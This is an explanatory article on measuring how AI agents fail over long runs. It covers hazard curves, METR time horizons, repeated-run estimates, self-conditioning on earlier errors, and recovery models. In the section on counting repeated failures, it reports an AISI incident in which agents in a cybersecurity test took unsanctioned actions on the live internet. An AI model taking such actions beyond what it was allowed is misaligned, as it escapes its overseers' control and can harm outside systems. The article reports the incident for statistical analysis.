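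This spread matters most at high success rates. Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty that takes a person 21 minutes. For a task picked at random, the 80% horizon was only 0.8 minutes. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones can raise it, because success can't go above 100%.

Moss originally claimed that METR's horizons describe tasks of average difficulty. METR researchers objected in the comments that METR's fit includes every attempt at every task near a given length, so it is closer to the success rate on a random task. Moss accepted that the original claim was wrong, but not that METR's method gives the random-task figure. If the researchers are right, METR's slope already reflects the spread in difficulty. The curve is then shallower than it would be for a task of average difficulty, and the k that Hamilton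 and Ord relied on is lower.

The size of the spread is uncertain because Moss treated all human times as exact, so the model counts errors in those times as differences in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model that treated tasks with measured times separately from tasks with estimated times. Its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, not many times shorter.

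Repeated attempts at the same task provide more direct evidence. Nguyen and Fithian grouped METR's data into run sets, each containing all attempts by one AI model at one task. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, and attempts were independent, about 60% of run sets should have contained only successes or only failures. The actual figure was 83%.

An agent with a 50% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts would get eight identical results less than 1% of the time. If it always succeeded at half the tasks and always failed the other half, its success rate would still be 50%, but every run set would be unanimous. The high share of unanimous run sets in METR's data therefore suggests that tasks of the same length differ considerably. Some tasks also seem to suit one model better than another, since Nguyen and Fithian allowed for extra agreement within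 run sets after accounting for each task's general difficulty.

### What a second run adds

Zhao uses this agreement to estimate k. With cumulative hazard Z(t/s)^k, a run of a given task succeeds with probability

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k).

If two runs of the task are independent, the probability that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k).

The last expression is the probability that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long with the same frailty. This is true for every value of Z, so it is also true of the average over all tasks. The repeat success rate for two runs, pass^2, is therefore

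pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k)·t).

Plotted against the base-2 logarithm of task length, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k. With a constant hazard, the shift is 1, so two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task.

In the table, all three agents have the same single-run curve, with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.8, so only the repeated runs distinguish them.

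| Hazard within each task | One run of a 10-hour task succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Task length with the same success rate for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 23.8 hours |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% | 20 hours |
| Rises (k = 2) | 50% | 43% | 14.1 hours |

More agreement between runs points to a rising hazard. Strong agreement means that tasks differ a lot in frailty, which flattens the single-run curve. If the observed curve is as steep as it is despite this flattening, success must drop steeply with length within each level of frailty, so k must be high.

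Part of the argument holds without the Weibull form. If the average hazard from the start of a task to time t never rises as t grows, doubling the task's length at most doubles the cumulative hazard. One run of the longer task is then at least as likely to succeed as two runs of the shorter task are to both succeed. The shift must therefore be at least 1, so a shift below 1 is evidence that the average hazard rises somewhere. A shift above 1 is less informative, because an estimate averaged over all lengths could hide a range in which the hazard rises.

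Two runs of the same task share the task's frailty but can differ in their early decisions. The method therefore removes the effect of task frailty but not of run frailty. A k below 1 could mean that each run becomes safer over time, or only that runs that began badly fail first. If k is above 1, the hazard of individual runs must on average rise even faster than k implies, because run frailty slows the rise in the average hazard of the surviving runs.

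### What METR's repeated runs show

METR has published the individual runs behind both versions of its time horizons, about 41,600 for the first and about 24,000 for the second, Time Horizon 1.1. The two releases share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

For each model, Zhao fitted the type of curve METR uses to the single-run success rates, then calculated the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded (if six out of eight runs succeed, 15 of the 28 possible pairs do). Zhao estimated 1/k by sliding the single-run curve along the time axis to match these shares. The confidence intervals come from repeating the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the task families.

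In Zhao's main analyses, no model in either release had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so none showed a statistically clear falling hazard. Zhao stresses that failing to detect a falling hazard is not evidence against one. The method also makes such an interval hard to obtain, because 1/k cannot exceed 1/β. For the leading models, 1/β was between 0.90 and 1.65, and many of the intervals were wider than 0.5.

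Intervals entirely below 1, which indicate a rising hazard, were common among the leading models (those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes).

| Runs or tasks included | First release | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed on humans | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | none available | 0 of 6 |

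When Zhao compared runs from different batches, GPT-5 had a 1/k of 0.30 in the first release (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54) and 0.45 in the second (0.23 to 0.82), so k was about 3.3 and 2.2, respectively. With k = 2, doubling the length of a task quadruples its cumulative hazard.

Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría (2026), who found that the 50% horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when an agent had to succeed in all four of four runs than when it had to succeed in one. Under Zhao's model, this implies a 1/k of about 0.6. This result does not independently confirm Zhao's finding, because both use the same METR data.

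The bottom half of the table is the main reason for doubt. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured human time. When Zhao left out the tasks without measured times, none of the ten leading models in the second release had an interval below 1. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates changed too. Across all eligible models, the median 1/k was 0.66 for the full set, 0.78 for tasks timed on humans and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Both subsets had a higher median than the full set, which suggests that combining the two kinds of task may have produced part of the effect. However, the medians don't all cover the same models, and Zhao hasn't identified the cause.

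### Possible distortions

Runs that are not independent can make a hazard appear to rise. For example, agents launched together may fail together because of the same outage. In one of Zhao's calculations, a correlation of 0.1 between runs lowered the estimate of 1/k from its true value of 0.5 to 0.37.

The comparison between batches is meant to avoid this. Zhao put two runs in the same batch if they started within an hour of each other, or if a chain of other runs linked them, each starting within an hour of the next. Overall, pairs of runs from the same batch agreed about as much as pairs from different batches. But the test would usually miss a correlation of 0.1, and for the leading models in the first release it could not rule out a correlation large enough to overturn the result, so the comparison between batches is the safer evidence for those models.

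Even that comparison can't remove correlations that persist from day to day. An agent that takes almost the same steps on every attempt will nearly always succeed or nearly always fail at a given task. The method would assign it a very high k, however its hazard changed during a run.

Selective reruns can also bias the estimate. If researchers repeat a task more often because agents keep failing it, the tasks with several runs are no longer typical of their length. In two of Zhao's examples, selection raised the estimate of 1/k from 1 to 1.14 and 1.73, which would hide a rising hazard. Other kinds of selection could lower it, and researchers can't tell from success records alone which kind occurred.

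Errors in human times threaten the finding less. If each recorded time is the true time plus random noise, the estimate of 1/k is too high, by 6% to 11% in Zhao's examples. If the recorded time is a smoothed guess and the true times scatter around it, the estimate doesn't change. Neither kind of error makes a constant hazard look like a rising one.

The analysis also assumes that the spread of frailty is the same at every task length. This is doubtful, since METR's long tasks differ in kind from its short ones. In two examples where the mix of tasks changed with length, the estimate was 0.70 in one and 0.32 in the other, when the true value was 0.5.

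Zhao's estimates also assume that the single-run curve is log-logistic, and a log-logistic curve can't reproduce the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The results for leading models changed little when Zhao dropped all tasks under eight minutes. But with a more flexible curve, every interval included 1, so those results couldn't show whether the hazard rises or falls.

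Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation, coding and drafting. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. Readers can verify the algebra for two runs in a few lines, so the claim that METR's curve cannot show a falling hazard is well supported. The claim that hazards rise depends on many data-processing steps and on many intervals with no correction for multiple comparisons. The code is public, so other researchers can test it.

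### Whether a long task is a short one continued

Even a perfect estimate of k would describe differences between tasks of different lengths. An analyst who reads it as a change in risk during a run has to assume that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and it can't be tested with METR's data.

If k really is 2, agents may become more likely to fail as they work, perhaps because their errors accumulate, or long tasks may be harder from the first minute. Changing a large program, for instance, may require an agent to understand more code before it makes its first edit. The hazard could then be constant within each task but twice as high in a two-hour task as in a one-hour task. Doubling the task length would quadruple the cumulative hazard, just as it would if k were 2.

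Researchers could separate these explanations by stopping a two-hour task at 30, 60 and 90 minutes of human work, defining success at each point, and running every version many times. If long tasks are harder from the start, agents should fail more often in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour task than in a complete 30-minute task.

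## Whether failure risk rises with run age and accumulated context

A more direct way to test whether age matters is to give an agent hundreds of nearly identical steps and record each one. The analyst can then compare step 10 with step 300 of the same run, without assuming that a long task is a short one continued.

Even then, a rising error rate has several possible causes, because all of these grow as a run gets older:

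- the length of the input, as earlier messages fill the context
- the number of the model's own errors in that context
- the number of past items that the model could confuse with each other
- the number of earlier results that the next step depends on

An ordinary log can't tell these apart because they increase together. Researchers have to hold one fixed while they change another.

### Errors planted in the history

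*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one of the words, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total.

The main tests covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, more than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, contained an error. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, only 14% of its runs would have contained an error by then.

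Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate itself was rising by counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the runs went on. The models did almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the difficulty seems to be keeping a running total while looking up numbers.

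Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version had the same number of earlier turns, so any difference between versions came from the errors. When the whole history was correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that longer input lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

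In this second effect, called self-conditioning, a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

Larger models such as Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but errors planted in the history still lowered their accuracy. Reasoning before answering made more difference than model size. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. This could be because of how developers train reasoning models, or because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Telling models to check their previous answers had mixed results.

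Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 looked-up numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. But a model that does well on this single-turn test could still become less reliable over a thousand turns.

### What self-conditioning does to the hazard

If failure means the first error, self-conditioning can't contribute to it, because the run has no earlier errors in its context. Self-conditioning affects the hazard only when a run can continue after some errors.

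Suppose a run fails at its third error. If the error rate is always 1% per step, the third error comes after 300 steps on average. If the rate jumps to 10% once the context contains an error, the average drops to 120 steps, 100 to reach the first error and 20 to reach the third. The hazard of failure then starts at zero, because no run can make three errors in one step, and climbs to nearly 1% per step by about step 50. It levels off after that because most of the surviving runs still have no errors. Self-conditioning can therefore shorten a run considerably without making the hazard rise throughout the run.

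Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (general research questions) resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes or misjudging their progress because of them. This is weak evidence that having earlier mistakes in the context caused the later ones, since an agent that misunderstands a task may keep making the same mistake whether or not its context includes the earlier ones.

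Errors can also spread without the agent imitating its earlier mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that leave out a filter or use a wrong ID early on and then build on the resulting table as if it were correct. Even perfect reasoning from that table then gives a wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues deliberately excluded this kind of error from their scoring, so the protection they found from reasoning may not extend to it.

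### A ledger with 400 entries

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, split a long task into parts to find out which fails first. The model keeps a ledger for 400 steps. Each new record has a short code and two numbers, and the model replies with the number of records so far, the code and the sum of the two numbers. If the code has already appeared, it must report a duplicate instead. The model's own answers stay in its context, including the wrong ones.

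The main tests ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning on 20 different series of records on each of two machines. Serval calculated a separate hazard for each part of the task, so a run that made an error in one part remained at risk in the others. The hazard of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards. The figures were almost the same on the second machine.

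The breakdown for the first machine shows where the extra errors came from.

| Type of error | Before step 200 | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a repeat from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Missed a repeat from 150 steps earlier | no such repeats | 20 of 80 |
| Missed a repeat from 300 steps earlier | no such repeats | 8 of 80 |
| Reported a new code as a duplicate | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

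The model was no worse late in the run at recognising a code from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The later steps were harder partly because only they could contain a repeat from 150 or 300 steps back. The task could also plausibly explain the false alarms, since a new code at step 300 can resemble any of nearly 300 old ones. Serval's design can't separate the effect of the number of codes from that of input length or elapsed steps.

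An operator would still face a higher risk in the later steps, whatever the cause. An agent running a shop accumulates past orders that it could confuse with today's, so its work may get harder even if its ability doesn't decline. But if the extra difficulty comes from the number of similar past orders, a shop with few orders could run for months without much increase in risk.

The rate of duplicate errors rose even without self-conditioning. When Serval counted only the steps before a run's first error of any kind, the model made 3 duplicate errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 (0.0011 per step) and 5 in 385 steps after it (0.013 per step), although these rates are based on only eight errors.

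The other parts of the task showed no clear rise. The error rate for copying the code and adding the two numbers stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049 per step in every period on the first machine, though the data don't rule out a doubling. The count had no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. Adding 1 to the previous count is much easier than keeping Sinha and colleagues' running total, so the result shows only that age alone didn't disrupt a very simple task. An agent's overall hazard can rise or stay flat with age, depending on which of these kinds of work it mainly does.

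Larger models made fewer duplicate errors. After step 173, the hazard of a first duplicate error was 0.013 per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.0016 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.0005 for the 32-billion-parameter version. The two larger models made too few errors to show whether their hazard rose. With the largest model, 5 of 20 runs made an error of some kind within 25 steps, and 6 made none in 400 steps. Frailty, meaning differences in underlying risk between runs, would produce this pattern, but the difference from the 8-billion-parameter model was not statistically significant under Serval's strictest correction.

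### Text that breaks a reliable counter

Serval also inserted a block of irrelevant text before each new record. The block appeared only in the current message, not in the history, so at step 100 the input was just 14% longer (about 6,670 tokens instead of 5,860). The counter, which had been perfect, failed in all 20 runs on both machines. On the second machine, half the runs had failed by about step 114.

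Input length is an unlikely explanation, because the runs without inserted text reached much longer inputs without losing count. The inserted text had no clear effect on copying and adding. The counter seems to depend on the last number the model wrote, since a wrong count that Serval planted in the history persisted. Irrelevant text before the new record may have disrupted the pattern of reading that number and adding 1.

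Useful text was similarly harmful. A list of the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors, but it also broke the counter in all 20 runs. When Serval repeated the rules of the task before every step, all eight runs on the second machine made a duplicate error within 25 steps.

Deployed agents constantly receive extra text, such as search results, notes from memory and reminders of their instructions. If they respond as Qwen3-8B did, a run's hazard could jump at any age because of text the scaffold just inserted. An analyst who plots failures only against age might then see a rise at hour ten without knowing that a new source of messages caused it.

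### Falling accuracy without a rising hazard

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) claims more generally that the hazard rises within a run. The study covered 10,664 runs by nine models, of which six were open models with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters and the others were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The models did four kinds of task: keeping account balances, following a changing variable, making a series of edits to a short text, and using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, each of which revealed the next. Tasks had between 2 and 32 steps.

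In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, which would mean that runs still on track became more likely to go wrong at each step. But the study also found that models rarely recovered after an error, and this would lower average accuracy even if the hazard were constant. If a model gets a balance wrong at step 5 and never corrects it, every later step that depends on that balance may also count as wrong, so average accuracy falls as more runs accumulate errors.

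A simple example gives exactly Mittal's figures with no rising hazard. Suppose 38% of runs are wrong from the first step, as might happen with the weakest models or hardest tasks. The rest have a constant hazard that catches 34% of them by the end, and no run ever recovers. Average accuracy is then

0.62 × 0.934 = 0.58 in the first third, and

0.62 × 0.709 = 0.44 in the last.

The second number in each line is the average share of the initially correct runs that are still correct. In this example, the first error comes on average about a fifth of the way through a run. Mittal reports roughly a third, so the example is probably too simple, but it shows that the fall in accuracy is compatible with a constant hazard.

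Mittal's results for tasks of different lengths are also mixed. Success fell geometrically with the number of steps in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, as a constant hazard predicts. (*The Horizon Gap* treats independent errors at each step as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law.) But on the chain of links, the stronger models declined faster than a constant hazard predicts. Under a constant hazard, success at 16 links should be the square of success at 8.

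| Model | Success at 8 links | Constant-hazard prediction for 16 | Actual success at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |

These figures are better evidence of a rising hazard than the fall in accuracy, because they count whole runs. But judging by the percentages, each figure seems to come from only about 15 runs. In the same test, Qwen2.5-7B's success rose from 7% at 4 links to 33% at 16, although a survival curve can never rise. Either chance strongly affects the results, or the longer chains differ from the shorter ones in some way besides length.

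Mittal also delivered all the steps of a task in one message. Accuracy was lower than when the steps were spread over several turns. As steps were added, though, it fell at about the same rate in both cases, so the use of multiple turns probably didn't cause the decline. Shortening the history made the decline steeper, and Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps matters more than the length of the context. But shortening the history also removed some of the model's earlier work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

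Summarizing the same data in METR's terms would suggest the opposite of Mittal's claim. Pooled over models, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 each time the number of steps doubled, which corresponds to a log-logistic slope β of 0.63. Read as a survival curve, this implies that the hazard falls from the start. Frailty is a likely reason, because the pool mixes models of very different ability.

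### An error rate that grows with every step

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose a formula for a rising hazard. They assume that the chance of an error at step i, if everything before it was correct, is

ε(i) = ε₀ + c·i,

where ε₀ is a base error rate and c is the amount added at each step. (They write c as γ/L, but the data determine only the ratio.) The chance of getting m steps right is the product of 1 − ε(i) over all m steps. Since 1 − ε is never more than exp(−ε), and the numbers from 1 to m add up to m(m + 1)/2,

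S(m) ≤ exp(−ε₀·m − c·m(m + 1)/2).

If the error rate is constant, c is zero and the logarithm of survival falls in a straight line. When c is positive, the second term makes it fall faster as m grows. For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues use ε₀ = 0.02 and c = 0.001, so the error rate is about 2% at the first step and 4% at the twentieth. Going from 20 steps to 40 doubles the first term, from 0.4 to 0.8, but almost quadruples the second, from 0.21 to 0.82. Near the point where half the runs have failed, the survival curve resembles a Weibull curve with a shape k of about 1.4.

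The test was a puzzle in which a model must sort items by swapping neighbours. The table compares GPT-4o's results with the formula and with a constant error rate chosen to reach 50% at the same point, about 22 swaps.

| Swaps needed | GPT-4o's accuracy | Growing error rate | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| 50 | about 10% | 10% | 21% |

The growing error rate fits better than a constant one, which a statistical test on 5,000 puzzles rejected. Guo and colleagues chose the parameters to fit these results, so the close match is not independent confirmation. Frailty can't explain the downward bend either, because it makes curves flatter.

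But a puzzle that needs 50 swaps may be harder from the first move than one that needs 10, because the model has to find the solution as well as carry it out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated the parameters from overall accuracy and didn't measure the error rate at each step when all earlier steps were correct. Their result is open to the same objection as METR's curves.

They suggest that the error rate grows because attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its text, becomes more diluted as the text gets longer. In five open models, attention spread out more with each step, and accuracy was lower when it was more spread out. But they estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in the error rate. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention to key earlier text, which they didn't measure separately.

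Accuracy dropped to 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps across the 12 models in the study. Models that reason at length before answering also declined, with Claude Opus 4.5 falling to 50% at 27 swaps, o3 at 29 and o3-mini at 31. This doesn't contradict Sinha and colleagues, whose reasoning models made a fresh calculation at every turn, while the puzzle requires one long chain of reasoning. When Guo and colleagues gave the models a program that solves such puzzles, accuracy on puzzles needing more than 20 swaps rose from 17%–42% to 76%–94%. An agent that can write or call programs may therefore avoid much of this kind of decline.

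### Vending agents with full memories

If longer input were the main reason agents fail, failures should happen while the context is growing and become no more frequent once it stops. In the vending simulation, the agent's context stopped growing at 30,000 tokens. Backlund and Petersson compared the day it reached that limit with the day sales stopped.

| Model | Mean days until memory is full | Mean days until sales stop |
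|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length can't by itself explain the decline. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because with nine models its 95% interval is about −0.56 to 0.75. It also rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its memory filled up.

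Even the higher figure would not show that full memories cause failure. An agent that sends many messages a day fills its memory sooner and has more chances per day to make a mistake, so the date its memory fills and the date it fails can be correlated without one causing the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context stopped growing, so something other than context growth must have ended those sales.

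Context length may still have some effect. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger memories did worse, though sales also declined with the smallest memory. A longer context could therefore make the hazard higher throughout a run without making it increase as the run goes on, because the context stays the same length for most of the run.

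### Consecutive errors in real work

Most of these experiments used small or older models on artificial tasks. The newest model named is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic work, software repairs and computer tasks, in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They used records from agents built on Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models, with each step labeled as correct or incorrect.

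| Work | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer tasks in a terminal | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Errors come in clusters, but these figures can't show that one error causes the next, because differences in frailty between runs would also produce clusters. Suppose 95% of runs have an error rate of 1% per step, 5% have a rate of 50%, and errors within each run are independent. A step is then wrong 37% of the time after an error and 2.3% of the time after a correct step, because most errors come from the fragile runs. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves.

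Even if one error causes the next, the risk of error may rise only slightly with run age. If the risk at each step depended only on whether the previous step was correct, a software agent's error rate would start at 3.0% and level off at 4.8% within a few steps. For the rate to keep rising over hundreds of steps, errors would have to affect much later steps, not just the next one.

Some mistakes late in a run seem to result from earlier ones. Rahman and colleagues used language models to judge whether each mistake was new or the result of an earlier one. The share of mistakes judged new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. The rate of new mistakes could still be constant or even rising, since their share also falls when inherited mistakes become more common. To find out whether an old run is more likely to make a new mistake, an operator needs the number of new mistakes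 per step among runs that have made none so far.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a language model to look for the earliest fault that led to failure in each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. With a constant hazard and runs of equal length, the median would be that early only if about 98% of all runs contained such a fault, so the risk may have been highest near the start. But agents often retry or wait for help after a fault, which lengthens the run and makes the fault fall earlier as a percentage of it. The study also left out successful runs, so it can't show how many agents reached the same step without a fault.

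## Failures an agent recovers from and failures that end the run

A survival curve for the first error counts an error that lasts two steps the same as one that ends the run. In Vending-Bench, one agent recovered and restocked its machine about 800 messages after giving up, while others never traded again. A multistate model can distinguish these runs because each run has a state that can change over time, and each possible change between states has its own rate.

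### A model with three states

Suppose a run is working, impaired or ended. A working run becomes impaired at rate a = 0.1 per hour. An impaired run recovers at rate r = 0.4 per hour and ends at rate b = 0.1 per hour, so recovery and ending are competing risks.

The first failure comes after 1/a, or 10 hours, on average. Each impairment lasts 1/(r + b), or 2 hours, and has a b/(r + b), or 20%, chance of ending the run. An average run therefore goes through five impairments before it ends. Each cycle takes 12 hours (10 working and 2 impaired), so the mean life is 5 × 12 = 60 hours. In general,

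mean life = (a + r + b)/(a·b).

| Change | Mean life | Hours working | Hours impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 hours | 50 | 10 |
| Recovery rate doubled | 100 hours | 90 | 10 |
| Impairment rate halved | 110 hours | 100 | 10 |
| Ending rate halved | 110 hours | 90 | 20 |
| No recovery at all | 20 hours | 10 | 10 |

The first failure comes at 10 hours in every row except the third. A test that stops each run at its first error therefore couldn't distinguish an agent that lasts 20 hours from one that lasts 100.

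The hazard of a run ending starts at zero, because a run has to become impaired before it can end. It reaches 1.6% per hour by hour five and levels off at 1.7%. How long a run has left depends on whether it is working or impaired, not on its age. A working run has 60 hours left on average, whether it is new or a week old, and an impaired run has 50.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses the same three states but measures time in steps. With a 3% chance of an error at each step and a 5% chance per step that an uncorrected error becomes final, raising the chance of recovery from 0 to 25% per step increases the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Preventing errors matters about as much as recovery in this model, although the paper concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery. If the recovery rate starts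 at 25%, doubling it raises the mean number of steps before final failure from 220 to 387, while halving the error rate raises it to 420.

### Counting repeated failures

If a run can continue after a failure, the analyst can count its failures. The mean cumulative function, M(t), is the average number of failures per run by time t. To estimate it, the analyst goes through the failures in time order and adds 1/n for each one, where n is the number of runs under observation at that time. Runs stop counting toward n when they are cut off, but a run that ends earlier still counts until its planned cut-off, because it is known to have no more failures.

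Suppose an operator watches four runs for 40, 40, 30 and 10 hours. The first run fails at hours 5, 6 and 7, and the third fails at hour 20. The estimated mean number of failures per run by hour 40 is 3/4 + 1/3, or about 1.08.

Three of these four failures came from one run within two hours. Failures in the same run are usually related, either because the run was fragile from the start or because one failure led to the next. An analyst who treats all four as independent will be too confident in the estimate. Resampling whole runs instead of single failures avoids this mistake.

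A real count shows how strong the clustering can be. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. If the actions were independent and every run had the same rate, they would have touched about

122 × (1 − exp(−19/122)) = 18 runs.

The chance of their touching ten or fewer would be less than one in a million.

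Differences between models explain part of this. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. But even if each model had its own rate, independent actions would have occurred in about 16 runs rather than 10, so most of the clustering was among runs of the same model. AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The average of 0.16 actions per run is a poor guide to the next run, because only 8% of runs had any such action.

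### Whether models recover from a wrong turn

A well-known claim is that language models don't recover from failures. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split instructions for tasks such as writing code or database queries into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance averaged 65%, compared with 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once.

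The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew considerably. The models guessed at missing details, proposed complete answers too early, and then relied too much on those answers. Laban and Hayashi conclude that when models take a wrong turn, they "get lost and do not recover".

That wording is too strong for long-running agents. A conversation continued after a wrong answer and counted as a success if a later answer was right, so some successes were presumably recoveries. The simulated user's job was also to supply missing details, not to point out mistakes, whereas a coding agent usually sees an error message when its program fails. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation as well. It attributes the decline to a gap between what the user means and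 what the model understands, not to a lack of ability, and reports a method that substantially reduces it.

Newer studies find that agents do recover from many errors. The largest, *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. *GTAGym* (2026) tests agents in a big-budget video game and records whether they recover from their first error within ten decisions. *ReflectPO* (2026) studies Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tasks that require a series of tool calls.

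| Source | Work | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Desktop tasks, three models | 54.8% of errors |
| Duan and colleagues | Web tasks, GPT-5 | 32.8% of errors |
| *GTAGym* | Video game, several models | 31.7% of first errors |
| *ReflectPO* | Tool calls, Qwen3-8B | 18.7% of wrong steps |

These rates aren't directly comparable. *ReflectPO* counts wrong steps, which gives more weight to long series of mistakes. *GTAGym* counts an error as uncorrected if the record ends too soon to tell, and Duan and colleagues do the same with errors still unresolved when a run ends. Some of these errors are right-censored in survival-analysis terms, so the true recovery rates may be higher.

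Recovery rates depend heavily on the model. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4%. In *GTAGym*, Astra (presumably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) had a pooled recovery rate of 65.7%, about twice the average for all models.

### Recovery gets less likely with time

The three-state example assumes that an impaired run is as likely to recover in its tenth hour of trouble as in its first. The timings Duan and colleagues measured contradict this. On desktop tasks, half of all recoveries took two steps or fewer, but the slowest took 78. Out of 100 errors, agents eventually correct about 55, at least 27 of them within two steps. That leaves at most 73 errors, of which agents later correct about 27. The chance of recovery drops from 55% when the error occurs to at most 38% two steps later.

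Frailty can explain why recovery becomes less likely the longer an error lasts. Agents correct the easy errors first and the hard ones remain, so the recovery rate falls even if no individual error gets harder to fix. An operator can still use the pattern, because an agent is more likely to need help with an error that has lasted several steps.

Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had recovered once, it corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. Selection could produce the same result, though. If an agent has corrected one error of a certain type, that type is probably easy for it, so it would do well on the next one even if it had learned nothing.

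Correcting only some errors seems to help little. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks in runs where they corrected every error, 18.0% where they corrected some, and 20.6% where they corrected none. In a multistate model, a run with two errors should therefore remain impaired until the agent has fixed both. Part of the difference in completion rates may come from easy tasks, on which agents both correct their errors and succeed.

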